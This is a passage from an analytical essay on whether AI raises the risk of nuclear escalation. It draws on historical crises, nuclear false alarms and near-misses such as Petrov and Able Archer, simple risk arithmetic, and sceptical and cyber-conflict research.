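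Most of Paul's cases ended in war, so it is impossible to tell from them how often governments felt the same pressure and kept the peace. He does describe some cases in which war did not follow. President Sadat of Egypt declared 1971 "the year of decision" but did not attack that year, largely because the Soviet Union had not delivered the weapons he wanted. By 1973 Egypt had received them. Paul thinks Egypt attacked that year because it feared losing a temporary advantage. But Egypt was also better able to attack by then, which might explain the war without any time pressure. Paul calls his article a preliminary effort and gives no effect sizes.

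His argument may fit the fear that AI will expose submarines better than it fits the fear of short warning times. A government that expected its rival's AI to find its submarines in three years might decide that it had to act before then. That would resemble the German or Japanese calculation in both timescale and motive, and it could happen without any change in the speed of warning or decision-making during a crisis.

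In 1941, the sociologist Theodore Abel went further than Paul and claimed that leaders decide to fight by calculation, long before the fighting starts, and never because of emotional tension. Holsti acknowledged that this contradicts his own hypotheses. Moltke's words in 1912 fit Abel's view, but the Kaiser's alarm over the torpedo boats and the tsar's hesitation fit it badly. If Abel were right about most wars, a few extra hours in a crisis would rarely prevent one.

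### Does technology drive escalation or serve leaders who want it?

The same doubt applies to new weapons. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge used three Cold War cases to examine whether technology makes wars escalate. She found little support for the idea that technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that leaders could otherwise have avoided. She thinks it is more likely to be an "intervening variable", a factor that sits between a cause and its effect. According to South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, on this view the main causes are political and strategic, and technology helps leaders carry out a decision to escalate.

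Leaders who expect to escalate may buy a new weapon for that purpose, so the weapon's presence in a crisis that escalated does not prove that it caused the escalation. Similarly, Moltke would have wanted an early war with or without a particular railway timetable.

Talmadge allows that technology might be necessary for escalation in some cases, so her conclusion does not make it harmless. Suppose leaders want to escalate in ten of 100 crises, but in four of those ten they lack the means until a new system provides them. The system raises escalation from 6% to 10% of crises without changing any leader's mind. In the earlier formula, E₁ − E₀ is four percentage points. A planner trying to prevent escalation would have good reason to care about that system.

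Three cases are also weak evidence against a general claim, and Talmadge chose them to probe a theory rather than sampling at random. They are useful for what they show about how leaders used technology.

### From days to minutes

In 1962, Kennedy received an estimate of ten days, which is 1,200 times as long as a 12-minute missile warning. A leader with days can consult allies, send messages to the opponent, sleep and change course, while a leader with minutes mostly picks from options that others prepared long before. A shorter deadline could therefore change the kind of decision a leader makes, not just how hard it is.

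The effect of time pressure might grow as the available time shrinks. It might also disappear below some point, because a president with eight minutes and one with twelve could both follow the same procedure. Evidence from longer crises cannot settle this, since data recorded in days are a poor basis for conclusions about minutes. Even the timing of events within a longer crisis is easy to get wrong when the data come in fixed calendar units. *Timing Is Everything* (Klinenberg et al., 2025) simulated a conflict in which each side reacted only to the other's previous action. Grouping the actions into fixed periods and applying standard statistical methods badly distorted both the size and the statistical significance of the estimated reactions.

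The mobilisation plans of 1914 may be a closer parallel to nuclear warning than the diplomacy of that summer. The German plan assumed that Russia would need more than six weeks to mobilise, so it was at risk if Russia had, as reported, cut five to seven days from its timetable. When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, Moltke replied that an army of a million men could not improvise. The Kaiser had time to change his mind, but Germany had no plan for an attack in the east alone. A state that prepared only one response to a missile warning would have the same problem even if its leader had a few more minutes.

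### Whether AI shortens the time at all

The analogy with past deadlines also assumes that AI leaves leaders less time. It can do the opposite, because the time left for a decision is the warning time minus the time that staff need to assess the warning:

**decision time = warning time − assessment time**

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a state has 12 minutes' warning of a missile attack and its officers need six minutes to assess the data, which leaves the leader six minutes. If AI cuts the assessment to two minutes, the leader has ten. But if AI also helps the attacker's missiles evade detection for longer, the warning time falls and the leader may lose the four minutes gained.

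| Situation | Warning | Assessment | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new AI | 12 min | 6 min | 6 min |
| AI speeds up assessment | 12 min | 2 min | 10 min |
| AI assessment, plus 3 minutes of human checking | 12 min | 5 min | 7 min |
| AI assessment and a faster attack | 8 min | 2 min | 6 min |
| AI assessment and a much faster attack | 6 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| Faster attack, but no AI in assessment | 8 min | 6 min | 2 min |

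The break-even point is an attack that removes four minutes of warning, and a faster attack leaves the leader worse off than before. The last row describes a state that has not adopted AI but whose rival has. This state loses the most time, so banning AI from its own warning system could increase the pressure on its leader. The ban would still make sense if the software were likely to raise false alarms.

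Time pressure depends on how long a decision takes as well as how many minutes are left. Paul cites a measure from the political scientist John Oneal, which divides the time available by the time leaders need to carry out their preferred course of action. If a leader needs five minutes to reach advisers and confirm an order, and has six, the ratio is 1.2. It rises to 2 in the second row of the table and falls to 0.8 in the fifth, where the leader can no longer do both in time. AI that set up the call to advisers faster would raise the ratio without changing the warning or the assessment.

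Past crises therefore cannot show whether AI would lengthen or shorten decision time. Analysts could answer much of this question by timing warning crews with and without the software and comparing the results with the flight times and detection ranges of the missiles they expect to face. The answer would differ between countries, because a state whose nearest opponent is a few hundred kilometres away starts with far less warning than one that faces missiles from another continent.

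Holsti's reading of 1914 suggests one reason to doubt that any extra minutes gained through AI would be enough to prevent a launch. Leaders may act on the time they believe they have, so a leader who has ten minutes but is sure that the enemy will fire again in five may decide within four.

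## Drawing lessons from nuclear near-misses

Leaders in 1914 and 1962 had days to decide, but officers who receive a false warning of a missile attack have only minutes. Writers on AI often cite these warnings because in the best-known case a man doubted a machine and may have prevented a war, and they infer that machines should not replace humans in that role. That inference depends on what happened, how close the event came to nuclear use, and how the known cases differ from the unknown ones.

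The most cited collection of cases is *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from Chatham House, a research institute in London. It describes 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have prevented nuclear use several times by making their own decisions, often against protocol.

### Four false warnings

On 9 November 1979, an exercise tape left in the live American warning system fed it test data that simulated a Soviet nuclear attack. Staff at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, checked a separate set of radars and found no missiles. NORAD tightened its rules on evidence the following year.

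At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, General William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call he corrected the number to 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski was due to tell Carter, Odom rang again to say that no other warning system had detected them. A faulty computer chip had caused the alarm. In both American cases, staff discovered the error by following a procedure of comparing one source with another, rather than by intuition.

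On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at a Soviet control centre for early-warning satellites when the system reported five American missiles. Protocol required him to pass the warning on at once, since Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. But Petrov expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not detect their trails. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that reflected sunlight might have triggered the warning.

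Petrov had superiors, and Lewis and colleagues accept that one of them might have reached the same conclusion. They also cite Valery Yarynich, a general who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, for the view that such alarms were frequent because the technology was unreliable. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, reports some evidence that Soviet officials distrusted their warning systems because they had concluded, on political grounds, that an attack was unlikely. If so, a warning that Petrov passed on would have reached other sceptics.

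On 25 January 1995 a warning did reach a head of state. Norwegian scientists had launched a large rocket to study the northern lights, and on Russian radar it looked like an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the message apparently never reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin received one of the briefcases that transmit launch authority. He spent several minutes on the telephone with General Mikhail Kolesnikov, following the rocket's path until it was clear that it would land outside Russia. The radar had worked properly, but the rocket was misidentified.

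### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 the Soviet submarine B-59 was carrying nuclear torpedoes near Cuba when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. Washington had told Moscow it would do this, but Moscow had not told the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. He could not reach the General Staff and thought that war might already have begun. He is supposed to have said, "We're going to blast them now!" The quotation comes from the recollections of Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, in a book published 40 years later.

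Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, persuaded Savitsky to wait for instructions, and Orlov thought that a political officer named Maslennikov also helped. B-59 then surfaced. Arkhipov was on that submarine partly by luck, but his consent was needed because a nuclear launch from B-59 required three senior officers to agree.

Arkhipov was also not disobeying anyone. The captains' orders allowed a nuclear launch if depth charges ruptured the hull, if the submarine came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow commanded it. Lewis and colleagues do not report that any of these happened. Petrov departed from protocol, but Arkhipov seems to have held his captain to it, so the two cases together are weak support for the claim that disobedience saved the world.

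On a second submarine, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready the torpedoes, mainly because he feared that his political officer would report him for hesitating. If he had never explained why, historians might now describe that order as a step towards nuclear war.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which staff rehearsed the procedures for ordering a nuclear attack. In the alarming account, Soviet leaders suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe did raise their alert. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), citing newly released American documents, adds that they loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. American commanders would ordinarily have raised their own alert in response, but Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots chose not to.

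Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries to dispute this account. Much of the account rests on RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project to detect preparations for a Western attack. Miles found that RYaN was far from operational in 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers calmly watched the exercise, which was similar to ones NATO held every year.

Torigian traces how the alarmed account spread, starting with the Soviet defector Oleg Gordievsky, who first made the claim in public. Perroots wrote in January 1989 that the two sides had narrowly avoided war. A presidential advisory board reported in 1990 that key Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack, although it found the depth of their concern during the exercise "difficult to gauge". Gordievsky and the board both relied on RYaN, so their accounts are not two independent confirmations of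 the claim.

Miles has the better evidence on what Soviet leaders intended because his sources come from the Soviet side, but those sources are incomplete. When Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2014, Soviet archives had released nothing on how the Politburo or the General Staff reacted to the exercise. The aircraft also fit both accounts, since an air force can load bombs to retaliate without planning to strike first. And if Soviet leaders were never seriously alarmed, Able Archer did not test how they would have behaved in a real crisis, so it is weak evidence for optimists too.

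### What counts as near

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the same history in *"On the brink" – really?* (2017). As Michaels summarises it, Tertrais found raised alert levels, vague threats and contingency plans, but no evidence that any government intended to use nuclear weapons. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

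Tertrais is measuring something partly different from Lewis and colleagues. "Near" can mean that leaders intended to use nuclear weapons, or that one more mistake could have led to a launch. Petrov's alarm does not count in the first sense, because it was never reported to leaders as a credible attack. In the second sense, an incident can count even if every leader wanted peace. Warnings about accidental and inadvertent escalation depend on the second sense, so the lack of any intention to attack does little to refute them.

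The second meaning, however, has no agreed scale. The 13 cases that Lewis and colleagues list for Chatham House include an afternoon in 1962 when British bomber crews waited at high readiness, and a false signal from Moscow that a British intelligence officer rightly ignored. They left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because misperception did not drive it, and all weapons accidents. Bennett also counts 13 close calls, but they are mostly different events, because his are cases in which a weapon might have detonated by accident or without authority.

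Even people involved in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how likely nuclear war had been. President Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the chance had been "somewhere between one in three, and even". Sorensen thought it impossible to quantify, and his own impression had ranged from better than even on one night to considerably less than a third at other times that week.

### Which events become known

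Governments decide which incidents historians can study. None of the 13 cases involves China, France or North Korea, but that is little evidence that their forces have had no near-misses. Pelopidas (2019), in *France*, reports that knowledge of key parts of French nuclear command is limited or contradictory. Britain and the United States have released more information, which makes them look more accident-prone. Lewis and colleagues say that their list of cases may be nearly complete or may cover only a small fraction of the total.

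The public record of nuclear near-misses is distorted in two directions. Officials have reasons to hide the worst failures, which makes the record too reassuring. But minor incidents, such as a false alarm that a technician dismissed in ten seconds, attract little attention from writers. As a result, the known cases probably understate how many incidents there were and overstate how dangerous a typical one was.

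Retellings of near-misses add drama. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says Petrov ignored the warnings and never informed his superiors, though he reported a false alarm to them. Common Dreams' *More We Learn About Nuclear Past, More Accident Seems Likely* (2014) says Yeltsin had inserted a nuclear key and was "two minutes away" from launching, while in the Chatham House account he was on the telephone, watching where the rocket went. According to The Nation's *Standing on the Brink*, an award-winning documentary on Able Archer relied on "major assumptions" where documents were missing. Scholars have even had to correct one another on the exercise's dates, as Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) did using a declassified Air Force document.

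Near-misses are also limited as evidence because, by definition, they all ended without nuclear war. If an alarm had led to war, historians would classify it as a cause of that war, or there might be no records left to study. An analyst who studies only near-misses therefore cannot compare them with alarms that led to war.

### What the count can bear

Eighty-one years without nuclear use in war put an upper limit of about 3.7% on a constant yearly risk, by the 3/*n* rule. Ten near-misses without a war put an upper limit of about 26% on the chance that any one of them becomes a war. The second figure sounds like new information, but it adds almost nothing to the first. With *k* near-misses in 81 years, the limit per near-miss is roughly 3/*k*, and the rate of near-misses is *k*/81 a year. Multiplying them gives

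**(*k*/81) × (3/*k*) = 3/81 ≈ 3.7% a year**

The number of near-misses cancels out of the upper limit on the yearly risk, so discovering ten more or removing Able Archer from the list would not change that limit. Removing Able Archer would, however, raise the upper limit on the risk posed by each of the nine remaining cases from 26% to 28%.

What matters is how near each event came. Hellman makes this point with a coin that has always landed on tails, the side that stands for peace. The record of tails alone says little about how the coin is weighted, but a toss that teetered on its edge before falling says more. The difficulty is measuring the teetering. If ten near-misses were all equally dangerous, the possibilities would be:

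| Chance that each near-miss becomes a war | Chance that all ten end peacefully | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.2% |
| 26% | 5% | 3.2% |
| 33% | 2% | 4.1% |

Ten peaceful endings would be surprising if every case had been as dangerous as Kennedy thought Cuba was. They are consistent with a risk of either 1% or 5% per case, although the yearly risk would be five times higher at 5%. If an analyst accepted Kennedy's odds for Cuba and gave the other nine cases 1% each, Cuba would account for most of the total risk, contributing an average of 0.4% to 0.6% a year over the period, compared with about 0.1% for the other nine together.

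### Fragile luck or working safeguards

An optimist can read the same ten cases as evidence that the safeguards worked every time, and a pessimist can read them as evidence that errors repeatedly got through most of the defences before someone happened to stop them.

The political scientist Scott Sagan supplied much of the theory behind the pessimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two accounts of organisations that handle dangerous technology. According to the first, backups, training and a strong safety culture can make serious accidents extremely rare. According to the second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", the parts of a complicated system interact in unplanned ways and faster than anyone can intervene, so accidents will happen sooner or later. Sagan thought the American nuclear record fitted the second account better. Safeguards can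 also create danger. A backup alarm, for example, is one more device that can go off by mistake.

One of Sagan's examples comes from the most dangerous day of the Cuban crisis. An American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, and two fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the heightened alert, the fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones. Sagan wrote that the only control left over their use was "the discipline of the individual pilots". The pilots did not fire, and an optimist can credit their training, but the alert that was supposed to protect the country had removed a safeguard.

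Evidence on how each event stopped would help to decide between the two views:

| Event | What stopped it | What still stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 exercise tape | Separate radars showed no attack | The president's decision |
| 1980 faulty chip | Other sensors had detected nothing | The president's decision |
| 1983 satellite alarm | Petrov's judgement, against protocol | His superiors, then the Soviet leadership |
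| 1995 rocket | Radar tracking, and a president who waited | Nothing except Yeltsin's own decision |
| 1962 submarine | A second officer, perhaps a third | The captain's orders and second thoughts |

The American false alarms look most like working safeguards, because the check was part of the design and another crew would probably have made it. Petrov's case looks more like luck. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble* describes a European project that developed a method for finding incidents where protocol violations or technical failures averted a disaster, and his would presumably be one of them. Still, an organisation that assigns an experienced officer to the post may be counting on him to use his judgement, even when it conflicts with protocol.

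The most useful missing number is how many false alarms were stopped by early checks. Suppose a warning system has three independent checks, each of which catches 90% of the false alarms that reach it. Out of 1,000 false alarms, 100 get past the first check, ten get past the second and one gets past the third. A historian who knew only about the ten that reached the last check could conclude that the system was often close to failure, though it fails once in 1,000 false alarms. If there had been only 20 false alarms in total, the same ten cases would mean that the first two checks together had stopped only half of them.

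The independence of the checks matters as much as their number. If all three officers disbelieve a warning for the same reason, such as a shared view that the enemy would never attack, a severe crisis could weaken all three checks at once. The calm that protected the Soviet Union during the false alarm of September 1983 might have been absent during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

Rowan's *A Perfect Record* notes that in 70 years no nuclear warhead had detonated by accident or been launched without authorisation. It also notes that the public can see very little of how the US government assesses the risk. Without access to those assessments, outsiders mostly have to infer how strong the early checks are from the rare cases that got past them.

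### Histories that nobody could observe

A different objection is that the record would look peaceful even if the risk had been high, because a sufficiently terrible war would have left nobody to study it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happened during some period, and *Q* the chance that observers would survive it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

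***PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)**

If the probability of a catastrophe (*P*) is 50% and the probability that observers survive it (*Q*) is 10%, only 9% of surviving observers would find a catastrophe in their past. An observer who took 9% as the true risk would greatly underestimate it.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He denies that our inability to observe our own extinction biases estimates of risk in the way that studying only surviving companies biases estimates of business failure. The formula is correct, but it takes *P* as known, when *P* is what an analyst is trying to find out. Treating survival as evidence shows the problem. If the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone were either 0.1% or 2%, and both seemed equally believable in 1945, humanity would have a 92% chance of surviving 81 years at the lower rate and a 19% chance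 at the higher one. Someone alive in 2026 should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 17%. Extinction was less likely at the lower rate, and this is relevant evidence even though, as defenders of the shadow argument would object, nobody could have observed extinction.

Observer selection could seriously distort only estimates of the risk of wars that kill nearly everyone, so the dispute hardly matters for most claims about nuclear escalation. Many nuclear wars would leave plenty of observers. Historians have studied Hiroshima and Nagasaki in detail. Some research that Lewis and colleagues cite suggests that even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, which would leave about three-quarters of humanity outside that group. With *Q* at 75% and *P* at 50%, 43% of surviving observers would find the war in their past, not far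 below the true 50%. The absence of smaller nuclear wars since 1945 is therefore evidence that such wars are unlikely, though it is weak evidence, as the 3.7% limit suggests.

### Would an AI have believed the warning?

The claim that "Petrov doubted the machine, and an AI would not have" rests on a comparison that nobody has made. It does not specify what the AI would do. The satellite software had already raised the alarm in 1983, and better software in its place might have recognised the sunlight. An AI that compared satellite data with radar would have automated the check that ended both American alarms. An AI with authority to order a launch would have removed Petrov and everyone above him from the decision. The case is a strong warning against giving an AI launch authority, but it provides much less evidence about the other two systems.

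The claim also depends on what the system had learned. Petrov judged the warning false mainly because five missiles made no sense as a first strike, and a program can use the same reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, that 1% of attacks would begin with only five missiles, and that the satellites falsely reported five missiles on one night in 1,000. Only about one such warning in 10,000 would then be real, and a program given these figures would dismiss it. A program trained only to recognise the flash of a missile launch, with no information on how rare attacks are, might report near certainty of an attack.

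The same reasoning could fail in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that night were 1 in 100, and 10% of attacks would begin with five missiles, the warning would be as likely to be true as false. Petrov's rule of thumb would then be unsafe for a person or a program to follow.

Petrov is an unfair benchmark for an AI that would replace a duty officer, because he is famous for having been right. He was filling in for someone else that night, and the usual supervisor might have followed protocol. A fair comparison would set the software against the range of officers who might have been on duty, and would count both the real attacks each would miss and the false alarms each would treat as real.

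The other cases do not support a single conclusion either. On B-59 no computer was involved, and the immediate danger came from a frightened human whom another human stopped. In 1979 the computer processed the data it received, which was test data that should never have been there. In 1995 a program that matched radar tracks to announced launches could have identified the rocket, but only if someone had entered the information from Norway's letter.

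Yarynich's remark about frequent alarms suggests that AI could lead officers to act on more false alarms even while producing fewer of them. Officers may have doubted the Soviet system because it was so often wrong. Suppose an old system produces 100 false alarms and officers believe 1% of them, or one alarm. If AI cuts the number of false alarms to five, but officers have come to trust the system and believe 40% of them, they will believe two.

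## Judging whether the research overstates the risk

The evidence on AI and nuclear escalation is weak enough that researchers could be exaggerating the danger or missing much of it. Some of the best sceptical arguments come from people who take military AI seriously.

### Why AI may not lead to war

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND examine six routes from AI to war. AI might give one state a large enough advantage to tempt its leaders into aggression, or a rival might attack out of fear before the state gains that advantage. AI might let states fight wars with less money and fewer deaths. If AI caused economic upheaval, leaders might try to turn public anger against a foreign enemy. AI weapons might take military action that nobody intended,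 and AI advisers might give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

The RAND researchers think none of these routes is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the remaining risk. These reasons are most convincing for the first four routes, where a leader has to choose war and, as Michaels argues about scenarios, needs a political motive for it.

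Unintended actions and bad advice matter more for nuclear escalation, because they could affect a government that is already in a crisis and wants to avoid war. An adviser that exaggerated the threat would weaken the crisis management that is supposed to contain it. The RAND argument therefore depends partly on safeguards that AI might change. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes a similar criticism of people who worry about AI, who tend to imagine future weapons being used in present-day wars.

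Mitre is himself concerned about AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the world's best programmers. He warned that such a model could upset the balance between cyber attack and defence.

Another sceptical argument is that no state will let a machine decide to launch. One practical reason, according to the AI Frontiers commentator, is that militaries want AI for finding and hitting moving targets repeatedly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets chosen in advance. Horowitz argues that many warnings assume governments will act against their own interests, because leaders want to keep control over escalation and militaries want systems that work. The difficulty of proving that AI is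 reliable has already slowed its adoption by the US military.

Testing is less reassuring for nuclear warning than for most other uses. Under the 3/*n* rule, software would have to pass about 30,000 tests without an error to show that it misreads fewer than one harmless event in 10,000. The tests would also have to resemble a real crisis, but Horowitz points out that developers can work only with simulated nuclear attacks.

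His optimism also depends on states being confident that their nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back. Such states have little reason to take risks with AI, while a state that fears losing its forces has more. North Korea may be in the second group. Its 2022 nuclear law allows a pre-emptive strike if its leaders judge that a fatal attack is coming, and Schneider thinks even a small doubt about its control over its weapons could push it towards such a strike. An argument that holds for most governments could therefore miss most of the added risk. If AI added 0.01 percentage points a year to the risk from each of eight nuclear-armed states and 1 percentage point to the risk from the ninth, the ninth would account for over 90% of the increase.

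The AI Frontiers commentator expects AI to make nuclear war more likely, even if humans keep control over launch, by intensifying arms races, confusing leaders and speeding up weapons. In the 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than the United States. Both "gaps" were imaginary, but the commentator thinks they contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. AI capabilities are harder to count than bombers, so a similar mistake is easy to imagine.

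Optimists also expect AI to improve warning of attacks, but the same surveillance that improves warning could either lower or raise the risk of escalation. War on the Rocks describes how machine learning could help drones and other mobile sensors watch larger and more dangerous areas. A government could use them to check whether a reported attack was real. Horowitz notes that persistent drone surveillance could also track a rival's mobile missile launchers, which might make the rival more likely to fire first.

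### Reasons to hold back

During the war in Ukraine, Matthew Costlow of the National Institute for Public Policy became frustrated that journalists, academics and officials often explained why Russia might use nuclear weapons but rarely why it might not. In *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* (2023), he found the same imbalance in four research reports on escalation published between 2008 and 2020. Two of them, including a detailed RAND report that Mueller co-wrote, each had only about two pages on the reasons for restraint. The other two had very little on the subject.

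Costlow lists 13 reasons a government might not use nuclear weapons first. Seven apply even against an enemy without nuclear weapons. For example, a nuclear attack might bring other countries into the war, drive away an important ally or encourage hostile states to build their own bombs. The other six concern nuclear-armed opponents. A leader might fear uncontrolled escalation, or expect an equal exchange of strikes to hurt their own side more. Leaders whose forces have done badly in the conventional war might also doubt that a nuclear attack would work.

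This is a fair criticism of anyone who estimates risk by counting ways a crisis could get worse. But four reports are a small sample, and counting reasons for restraint is no better a way to estimate risk than counting dangers. One strong reason to fire could outweigh all 13 reasons for restraint. Costlow accepts this and says he is not predicting that wars will stay limited.

Costlow's list, like Michaels' political test, is of little use for malfunctions and false alarms. He considers only political reasons and assumes that leaders have the command systems they need to act with restraint.

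However, fear of accidents can itself restrain governments. Costlow places Schelling in an "optimistic" school that expects leaders to be careful because they know a crisis could get out of control. On that view, unreliable AI might make governments more cautious in a confrontation. This would reduce the number of dangerous crises, but each remaining crisis could be more likely to end in an accident, so the overall risk could rise or fall.

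### What happened to the warnings about cyberattacks

Cyber operations offer a rough test of earlier warnings about digital technology. Schneider's review contrasts theorists who predict nuclear escalation with researchers who find little of it in practice. Those researchers have examined large sets of incidents and attacks during conventional wars, and run wargames and survey experiments. In some cases, cyber operations seem to have calmed a crisis.

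Warnings and doubts about cyber conflict appeared over the same period. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay published doubts about cyberwar in 2013, and new warnings about nuclear stability were still appearing in 2025. The warnings and doubts also mostly concerned different events, because the reassuring cases include milder attacks such as Stuxnet, which damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear facility. It would therefore be too simple to say that the early forecasts failed.

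Suppose a reader gave a 50% chance to the broad claim that cyberattacks usually make crises more violent. If the observed record had a 20% chance of occurring when that claim was true and an 80% chance when it was false, the reader should lower that estimate to 20%. But the reader has no reason to change their estimate of the narrower claim, that an attack on nuclear command could lead to nuclear use, if the record would be equally likely whether or not that claim was true. The 580-player cyber game is more relevant to the narrower claim, and in it the teams whose command systems were vulnerable showed restraint.

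How far the cyber record applies to AI depends on why cyberattacks caused so little escalation. Schneider reports several explanations:

| Explanation for restraint | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Lindsay and Gartzke: cyberattacks have limited or short-lived physical effects | Possibly to AI that analyses intelligence, but not to AI that directs missiles or drones |
| Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan: the tools are hard to build and maintain, so they are clumsy for coercion | Less well, since militaries can use AI for targeting every day |
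| Sarah Kreps and Schneider: cyberattacks may provoke less emotion than other uses of force | Only if the AI operation does not kill anyone |
| Lindsay and Joseph Nye: civilian and military systems depend on each other, so attackers hold back | To attacks on shared computer networks, but probably not to weapons |

The comparison therefore works best for AI used in espionage, analysis and cyber operations, and poorly for AI in conventional weapons. US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the AI-assisted campaign against Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). A nuclear-armed government under that kind of attack would have far more to fear than one whose computers had been disabled.

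AI in a warning system also differs from an enemy's cyberattack in that the government itself chooses whether to use it. The government can therefore test the system first, but officials might trust it too much because they approved it and paid for it.

### Which cyber routes remain dangerous

Schneider thinks network structure can explain some of the disagreement. In a centralised network, a few hubs handle most of the information. This makes the network efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network with many small hubs and several paths between them is harder to disable, but more expensive and complicated.

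These structures create different risks. If a rival's nuclear network has only a few hubs and is separate from its conventional forces, an attacker can be fairly sure what a cyberattack would achieve, and might be tempted to combine it with a nuclear first strike. If the same hubs also serve conventional forces, an attack meant to win a conventional battle might damage nuclear command by mistake. In a dense network that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, the main danger is an accident that nobody anticipated because the system is so complex.

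Modern warning systems use so many sensors that hacking one would probably achieve little. AI can also help maintain the overall picture when some sensors fail. An attack on a national command post would be much more dangerous, but Schneider considers those posts the hardest targets to reach. Sabotaging the components of many nuclear weapons at once would take years of work inside an opponent's supply chain.

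She is most concerned about false data in the centres that process sensor information. Operators may not understand how the algorithms reach their conclusions, so a small manipulation could make them distrust everything they see. If nuclear forces are already on alert and commanders have authority to launch, confusion or panic could then lead to nuclear use. This route to nuclear use most resembles the warnings about AI, because the centres increasingly use machine learning to process the information.

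Schneider writes that such manipulation could make the chance of accidental nuclear use "extraordinarily high". She gives no number and argues from network theory, not from observed cases. She also notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, in wargames and during the Cold War. The evidence supports her view that false data is a more plausible danger than a disabled command post, but it does not support a high probability of nuclear use. She concludes that cyber operations will probably not have the catastrophic effects on nuclear stability that many people fear.

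### How research could understate the risk

Even if RAND's six routes were all unlikely, a seventh that no one has thought of could still be serious. The risk from unknown routes is real but hard to use in an argument, because anyone can add an unknown danger to any estimate, and AI may also prevent wars in unknown ways.

Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* gives its author's rough estimate that the routes it describes together make nuclear war over the next 30 years around 30% more likely. This increase is relative, so if the chance without those routes were 10%, it would rise to 13%, or by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The author presents the post as a map for future research, not as findings, so the number is best treated as one person's informed guess.

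Secrecy about failures and near-misses makes the public record look too reassuring. It is harder to tell whether wargames overstate or understate the risk, because the players are in no real danger, and panic might make real leaders either fire or hold back.

AI has also changed faster than much of the research. The RAND and CNA workshops took place before the release of ChatGPT, and players in the Stanford wargame never used a working AI. Foreign Policy predicts that over the next few years militaries will adopt AI agents, which can act as well as advise, for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations. A study of how players respond to a ship's defence system is weak evidence about a crisis in which both sides' agents are probing each other's networks.

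More capable AI is not necessarily more dangerous. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people at first trust a new technology more than it deserves and may later trust it too little, so they could miss its errors early on and ignore a correct warning later. Older studies may therefore understate the risk while a system is new and overstate it once the system has improved and its users know its limits.

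Competition might also weaken governments' reluctance to use AI. A press article reposted as Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* reports that AI experts and strategists think Russia and China already use AI in their command-and-control systems, and that the United States will need to do the same to keep up. This claim about secret systems needs better evidence. But the belief alone could influence what the United States buys, much as the imaginary missile gap influenced American thinking.

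Even a small increase in risk can matter when the harm is so large. If AI added 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a war that killed 10 million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives a year. A hundredth of that increase would still mean an expected loss of 100 lives a year. This is a good reason to study small risks, but it is not evidence that AI creates them. If AI instead reduced the yearly chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 10,000 lives a year, and banning it would be as harmful as allowing AI that raised the chance by the same amount.

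### Is the field biased?

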